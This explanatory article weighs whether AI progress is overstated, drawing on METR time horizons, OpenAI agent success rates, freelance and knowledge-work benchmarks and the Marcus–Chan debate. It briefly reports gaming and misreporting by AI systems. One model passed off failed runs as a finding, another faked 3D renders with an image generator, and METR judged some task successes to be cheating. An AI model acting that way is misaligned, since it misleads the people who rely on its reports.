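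In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Critics had accused Apple's researchers of a similar mistake with the Tower of Hanoi. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

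Hong found related problems in the November models, which reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own work may not help much. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. The October models, for example, could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

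The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also less striking than it sounds, because tasks that models master are removed from the test. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Progress has also been quick. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an experiment in February in which models failed all three tasks that an Epoch researcher tried to automate.

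### Developers who thought they were faster

Even a model that can't finish a job alone may save a person time. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

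That figure is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

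The first trial still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, so surveys of users are weak evidence of productivity.

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* compares the 19% slowdown with METR's best-known result, that the length of software tasks AI can complete grew exponentially over six years. The two findings are compatible because the trial measured how much AI helped experts with code they already knew, while the growth result comes from agents working alone on self-contained tasks.

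### How long a task can a model finish?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

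chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the human working time, H is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t/H)ᵇ must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). If b is small, the curve is flat and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data:

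| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

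For Claude Opus 4.6, b is about 0.6. On that curve, its predicted chance of success is 90% on tasks that take a person 18 minutes and 33% on tasks that take 40 hours. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

If Opus made errors independently and at a constant rate, and had a 50% chance of getting through 12 hours of work without one, it would have an 80% chance of getting through 3.9 hours. Its actual 80% horizon was 70 minutes, so it must have failed many short tasks for reasons other than their length.

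METR describes how GPT-5's successes and failures cluster by task. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking GPT-5 to try again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

Choosing the 50% or 80% horizon can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 had almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although both figures are too uncertain to rank the two models confidently.

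METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the table above, the 80% horizons are about 4 to 10 times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the same is true of Astra and a work week is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours.

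Long time horizons are hard to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or more, so METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

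Cheating makes test scores an even less reliable guide to real work. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these figures reliable. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

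### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the results, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
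|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and people who learn what an agent does well will get a higher success rate from the same model.

These figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks at roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also compares horizons, at 80% success, and estimates that those extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

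The size of that gap is doubtful, partly because Naam inferred the METR horizons from models' scores on Epoch's benchmark index. The two sets of times also differ in meaning, since METR times people who are new to a task, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code and may need three hours for something that would take a newcomer days. OpenAI also counts an agent as having failed if it needs one hint from a person. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in definition alone.

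Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models and serve them to users. Agents had this low success rate even though programs can test code automatically, so being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee success.

OpenAI's researchers value agents even though the agents fail more than half of the longer tasks. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers interviewed for the report also criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". The question about staff was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious about such answers.

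### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a client's instructions and a finished product by a paid professional. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

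When the index came out in 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

The best rate rose sixfold in less than a year, but part of the increase may come from better test conditions. The newer models used stronger harnesses, in which a second agent criticized each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the others. A paying user could arrange similar conditions, so the newer scores are more realistic but harder to compare with those of older models.

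Much of the work still looked better at first glance than it was. Asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a convincing picture, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and make realistic images from it. Its 3D model was misshapen, so it used an image generator to fake the images.

The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased. The models still couldn't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Time horizons therefore don't describe this kind of work well, and METR says that its horizons apply mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

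### Why tests and work diverge

Automatic grading is one reason test scores can overstate how well agents do real work. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it may miss faults that would make a colleague reject the code. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human decisions about earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than double the scores from human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. To catch a fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, the judge would have needed to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weak at using 3D software.

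Tests also give a model exact instructions, whereas an employee often has to decide what the task should be. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three work-like benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

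METR's new test set includes some of this more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to research than fixing a known bug, but their grades depend on a few experts' opinions.

Models also have trouble at work when they lack context. A test usually supplies everything the model needs, while the facts an employee needs may be spread over months of messages or exist only in a colleague's memory. Artificial Analysis built a benchmark, AA-Briefcase, from projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly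 AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

One mistake fails a task under this all-or-nothing scoring, as in Apple's puzzles. With a 3% success rate, much of the work on the other 97% of tasks may still be useful, but someone would have to find and fix the mistakes.

That checking has a cost, which benchmark scores leave out. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes the whole task after a failure, the expected time with the agent is

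c + (1 − p)T

The agent saves time only if checking its work takes less than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a task that takes a person three hours, checking must take less than about 83 minutes at a 46% success rate, or 45 minutes at 25%. These limits assume that failed work has no value, which is pessimistic, and that the person catches every mistake, which is optimistic.

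The effort needed to check a model's output can vary greatly from task to task. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. A proof checker can do most of the checking in mathematics, but an employee who had to read a hundred business plans to find one good one would do better to write the plan without the model.

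## Do these failures show that AI progress is overstated?

They show that test scores can make present models look more capable than they are, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving or how far current methods can go. People who call AI progress "overstated" may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do now | Tests with changed or new questions, and trials on real work |
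| Forecasts exaggerate the pace of improvement | Repeated measurements of successive models, compared with earlier forecasts |
| The present approach can't reach general intelligence | A proof, or a known cause of failure that survives attempts to fix it |
| Words such as "thinking" give a false picture of what models do | Experiments on reasoning traces and on what happens inside the network |

Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" tested a few models from early 2025, so its results mainly show what those models could do then. Shojaee and colleagues describe the weakness in their abstract as "limitations in exact computation", but many readers drew wider conclusions. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

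### Do scores exaggerate present ability?

A benchmark score can be inflated, for example because the model saw the questions in training. Readers can also take an accurate score to mean more than it does. James Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* challenges the common assumption that models' general abilities and usefulness in real work rise with their benchmark scores.

Later evidence supports Fodor's caution. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but one did much better than the other on Epoch's own work.

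*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay by a skeptic, argues that people should read companies' model announcements as advertising for customers and investors. It criticizes a write-up that mostly restated Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Mythos. This concern is a good reason to prefer outside tests, but it doesn't apply to results that anyone can check, such as a computer-checked proof.

Benchmark scores can also understate ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that kept its private reasoning. Lowering every benchmark score by the same amount would therefore not give an accurate measure of ability.

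The puzzle failures show that a model with a high score in competition math may still make a mistake partway through a list of 255 simple moves. They can't show how much the math score overstates the model's usefulness, because no one has measured how often real work requires a model to write out such a list without using a program.

### Is the pace slower than people say?

A study of one generation of models can't show whether AI progress is overstated. The most detailed recent measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

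METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

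The index may share the faults of the benchmarks it is made of, but the ratio of 1.9 between the new rate and the old one is wrong only if scores have become more or less misleading over time. If scores exaggerated real gains by the same proportion throughout, both rates would be too high by the same factor, and their ratio would still be 1.9. But suppose 90% of the gain in scores was real before October 2025 and only 60% has been real since. The true acceleration would then be 1.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.3. This could happen if newer models were trained more on problems like those in the benchmarks.

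Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. This makes METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration especially hard to assess.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. News reports can omit this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

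Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration in several measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It similarly warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The available measurements therefore contradict the claim that the pace of progress is overstated for checkable tasks such as math and coding. There is too little data to say whether it is overstated for other kinds of work.

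Past errors are a reason to distrust some forecasts. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls working on speech technology in the 1990s, when many in the field thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away. In a collection of his predictions, Bill Gates expected speech recognition to become mainstream by various dates from 2002 to 2015. Meeting the field's expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. But METR's estimate compares two rates of improvement that have already happened, so it is not a forecast of this kind.

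### Marcus and the limits of training data

Gary Marcus drew the most sweeping conclusion from Apple's experiments. In "A knockout blow for LLMs?", he noted that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. If a billion-dollar system could not do the same, he wrote, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) "seem truly remote". AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

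The underlying argument, which Marcus has made since 1998, is that neural networks generalize well to examples like the ones they trained on but tend to break down on examples outside that range. Suppose a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, all of them even. Every number ends in 0, so the network can learn to write 0 as the last digit whatever the input, and it will then miscopy every odd number. A person would see at once that the task is to copy. Marcus found in a 1999 experiment that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

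If this argument is right about why models fail, later models may solve more problems but should keep failing on problems unlike those in their training data. In June 2025, Marcus wrote of language models that "they are great" on familiar problems with no wrinkles, but "On anything else they are suspect."

Results from 2026 count against a strong version of this claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning problems with random names as with normal ones, and AI systems learned unfamiliar games and proved open theorems. A weaker version is very hard to test because companies keep most of their training data secret. A critic can always suggest that the problems a model solved resembled something in the data and the problems it failed did not. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to decide how far each problem is from the training data before seeing the results.

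### Kambhampati's moving horizon

Subbarao Kambhampati shares some of Marcus's doubts but thinks the limit is less fixed. In a message that Marcus quotes in "A knockout blow for LLMs?", Kambhampati wrote that reasoning models don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm, but that this is "not a complete deal killer". He thinks they learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches.

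In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple's researchers had exposed the models' "inference horizon", the limit of their training and their ability to follow steps. The magazine adds that newer models seem to have extended this horizon, though unevenly. Kambhampati doesn't deny that the models work. When asked about OpenAI's solution to a famous open problem in geometry, he said, "We are in wondrous times." He objects to researchers who claim an ability now because models may eventually have it, which he calls "investment" rather than "science".

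His account fits the later evidence better than a fixed barrier does, because the point of collapse moved. But it would also have moved if models had learned the correct procedure and were making fewer mistakes per step. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train a model on puzzles up to a known size, then ask it for single moves from much larger puzzles, so that errors couldn't build up. A model that had learned the procedure should do about as well as it did on the smaller ones, while a model that had learned to imitate solutions of familiar sizes should do worse.

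### Chan's reply

Lawrence Chan's *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues that Marcus's conclusion wouldn't follow even if language models could never carry out thousands of steps by hand without an error. Chan places the Apple paper in a 60-year series of claims about what neural networks can't do. Usually, researchers build a simple task, show that current networks fail on large enough versions of it, and conclude that the networks have a fundamental limitation.

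According to Chan, such arguments assume that a system either truly generalizes or merely memorizes. People don't fit this division, since they catch balls without solving the equations of motion, and most mathematicians work by intuition rather than by writing out formal steps. Chan suggests that a learner may start by memorizing examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb and eventually deeper ones. It is more useful to ask how well those rules carry over to tasks that matter.

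Chan's other point is that people also fail at long mechanical tasks. Whether this answers Marcus depends on what AGI means. Marcus wants a system that combines human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, so a failure that people share still counts against it. Chan is interested in human general intelligence, which includes recognizing when a task needs a program and writing one.

Even by Marcus's standard, the Tower of Hanoi failure is weaker evidence against a model that can run code, because the computer executes the steps reliably. Marcus has long favored combining neural networks with symbolic programs, although in 2025 he considered models' code unreliable too. So the dispute over whether "the present approach" can reach AGI is partly about whether a language model with a code interpreter counts as that approach or as the combination Marcus recommends.

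Whether later models will fail at the same point depends on what caused the failure. If the collapse came from small errors at each move, a modest improvement in accuracy would let later models solve harder puzzles before collapsing. If no network of this kind could carry out the procedure, later models would fail at the same point. Apple's experiments did not distinguish between these causes, so they could not show that the limit was fundamental.

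Chan sets out what would make a better case. It would need a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, it would have to explain why the limit matters for the things models already do well, and it would have to show why researchers couldn't overcome it. Chan names three developments that might qualify:

- Developers become unable to train models with more computing power than they already use.
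- Models go on being easily distracted by irrelevant details.
- Reliability stops improving at a level far below that of people.

By late 2026, the evidence on distraction and reliability suggested that AI progress was not overstated. In a rerun of Apple's school math test, truly irrelevant details barely affected the models. Models could also complete increasingly long software tasks with 80% reliability. But they remained unreliable at much open-ended work, so progress there could still stall far below human level.

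### How far do the mathematical successes generalize?

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from before the first reasoning models, describes a pattern in which critics say that language models can never do something and then the next version does it. This pattern is a good reason to doubt the next such claim, but it doesn't show that every limit will be overcome, because the first ones overcome may have been the easiest.

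In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it means much outside mathematics. He argues that Claude could not have done it without months of guidance from Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. Fields such as medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but did not generalize to much else.

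His point about human guidance is fair for this proof but not for many others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Some important results didn't depend on Lean either. When Quanta Magazine asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether Lean had helped with the company's geometry proof, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

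Marcus also says that the Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". According to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later admitted that the page count was a joke and that the proof is about 60,000 pages long. That is still far too long for anyone to learn much from it as it stands.

The comparison with Deep Blue understates what current models can do. Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose models prove theorems, write software and learn new games. Marcus's claim that progress has depended on being able to verify answers is better supported, since METR and Epoch AI both limit their findings to tasks with verifiable answers.

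Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, accepts much the same limit but draws a very different conclusion. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. He and Marcus roughly agree that AI will improve fastest where results can be tested, but they disagree about how much of what matters can be tested. Negotiating a contract has no clear test of success, but much AI research does, and progress in that research could eventually make AI better at negotiating contracts too.

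### Chosen failures and chosen successes

Both sides argue from striking examples, which can't measure average ability. If a model does 950 of 1,000 everyday tasks correctly, a critic could publish 50 real failures and an admirer 50 real successes. Someone who saw only one set might conclude that the model always fails or that it never does. To find the true figure of 95%, a researcher would have to choose tasks without knowing how the model would do on them.

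Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions is a selected set of failures in this sense, while OpenAI's 377 results are selected successes. Those results don't give a success rate without the number of problems OpenAI's model attempted.

Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier results, where it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good reply to the charge that enthusiasts chose the example afterwards. But it doesn't show how often the same methods would succeed on other problems of similar difficulty, and an earlier attempt on the hypothesis with Claude had failed.

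### Do words such as "thinking" mislead?

The names researchers give to parts of a model can overstate what it does, whether or not it does its job well. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. He called the flattering names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase Quanta Magazine applies to "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens".

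If researchers followed McDermott's exercise and called a reasoning trace "intermediate text", DeepSeek's training would still have made its model far better at competition math. But the name would no longer suggest that the text records how the model reached its answer. That claim needs separate evidence, and the experiments on traces give good reason to doubt it in many cases.

The difference matters most when someone has no other way to check an answer. Melanie Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful although no one knows exactly how it makes its predictions. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where they can't verify the results.

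Pieraccini has a similar complaint about "agents". He considers language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but thinks people surround them with comfortable illusions about autonomy, science, knowledge, craft and the market. Many companies now divide a job among several agents with their own names and roles, as if they were employees. In one research system, agents play a chief executive, a programmer and a tester. People divide work because no one can know or remember everything, but that reason applies much less to a single large model.

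Pieraccini tested this with a travel-planning task. Given the same amount of computing, a single agent did as well as teams of agents, and the teams added cost and more places where something could go wrong. He had not yet published the details, and one task isn't enough to settle the question. He also gives good reasons to use several agents, such as letting one check another's work or limiting what each has permission to do.

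De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, millions of lines of Lean code are not a proof. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from their work, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain. The organizations behind Lean and mathlib said they were fully confident that the proof is correct.

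### What each side predicted

Few of the arguments from 2025 included predictions precise enough to check. Marcus gave no date or test for his view that anyone who sees language models as a direct route to AGI is "kidding themselves". "The Illusion of Thinking" did not name a puzzle size that later models would fail to solve. Chan described what would count as a real limit but did not predict whether or when it would appear.

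METR's research on time horizons implied a forecast that people can check. In March 2025, METR found that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months, or growing a little over threefold each year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time for the most recent models was about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth each year. It also includes a scenario in which growth returns to the slower rate by the end of 2026.

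Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 13 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. If it had doubled every 3.5 months, it would have reached about 35 hours. METR estimated Astra's horizon at about a work week, or 40 hours. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly while getting harder to measure.

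The match with the faster trend is only approximate. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. METR has also changed its tasks since then. But the gap between 13 and 40 hours is large enough to suggest that the original trend was too slow.

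The table compares this forecast with other claims from both sides that later evidence can test. One is a remark by the software engineer Gorgi Kosev, which Marcus quoted with approval.

| Source and date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati's team, 2024 | Language models can't produce correct plans by themselves | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning problems without tools |
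| Marcus, 2024 | Verifiable methods will help math more than other fields | Right so far |
| Programmers in METR's trial, early 2025 | AI will cut their working time by 24% | They took 19% longer |
| METR's trend, March 2025 | Time horizons double every 7 months | They doubled about every 3.5 months |
| Kosev, June 2025 | Language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems" | AI systems proved open theorems in 2026 |
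| Forecasters, November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis will come in 2035 | It came a week later |

The programmers overestimated how much AI was helping them at the time, while AI improved faster than METR's trend implied and the Riemann forecasters expected. A person could easily make both mistakes. Six claims are too few to show which side forecasts better, and the claim from Kambhampati's team was fair for the models of its time.

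Marcus's most detailed predictions were about business. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he recalls warning in 2023 that no company would have much of a technical advantage, that competition would lower prices, and that profits would be hard to earn. He believes all three have happened. He allows that models may be getting more reliable, but says they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested in them. He could be right even if models become more capable than anyone forecast, because a company can lose money on a product that works.
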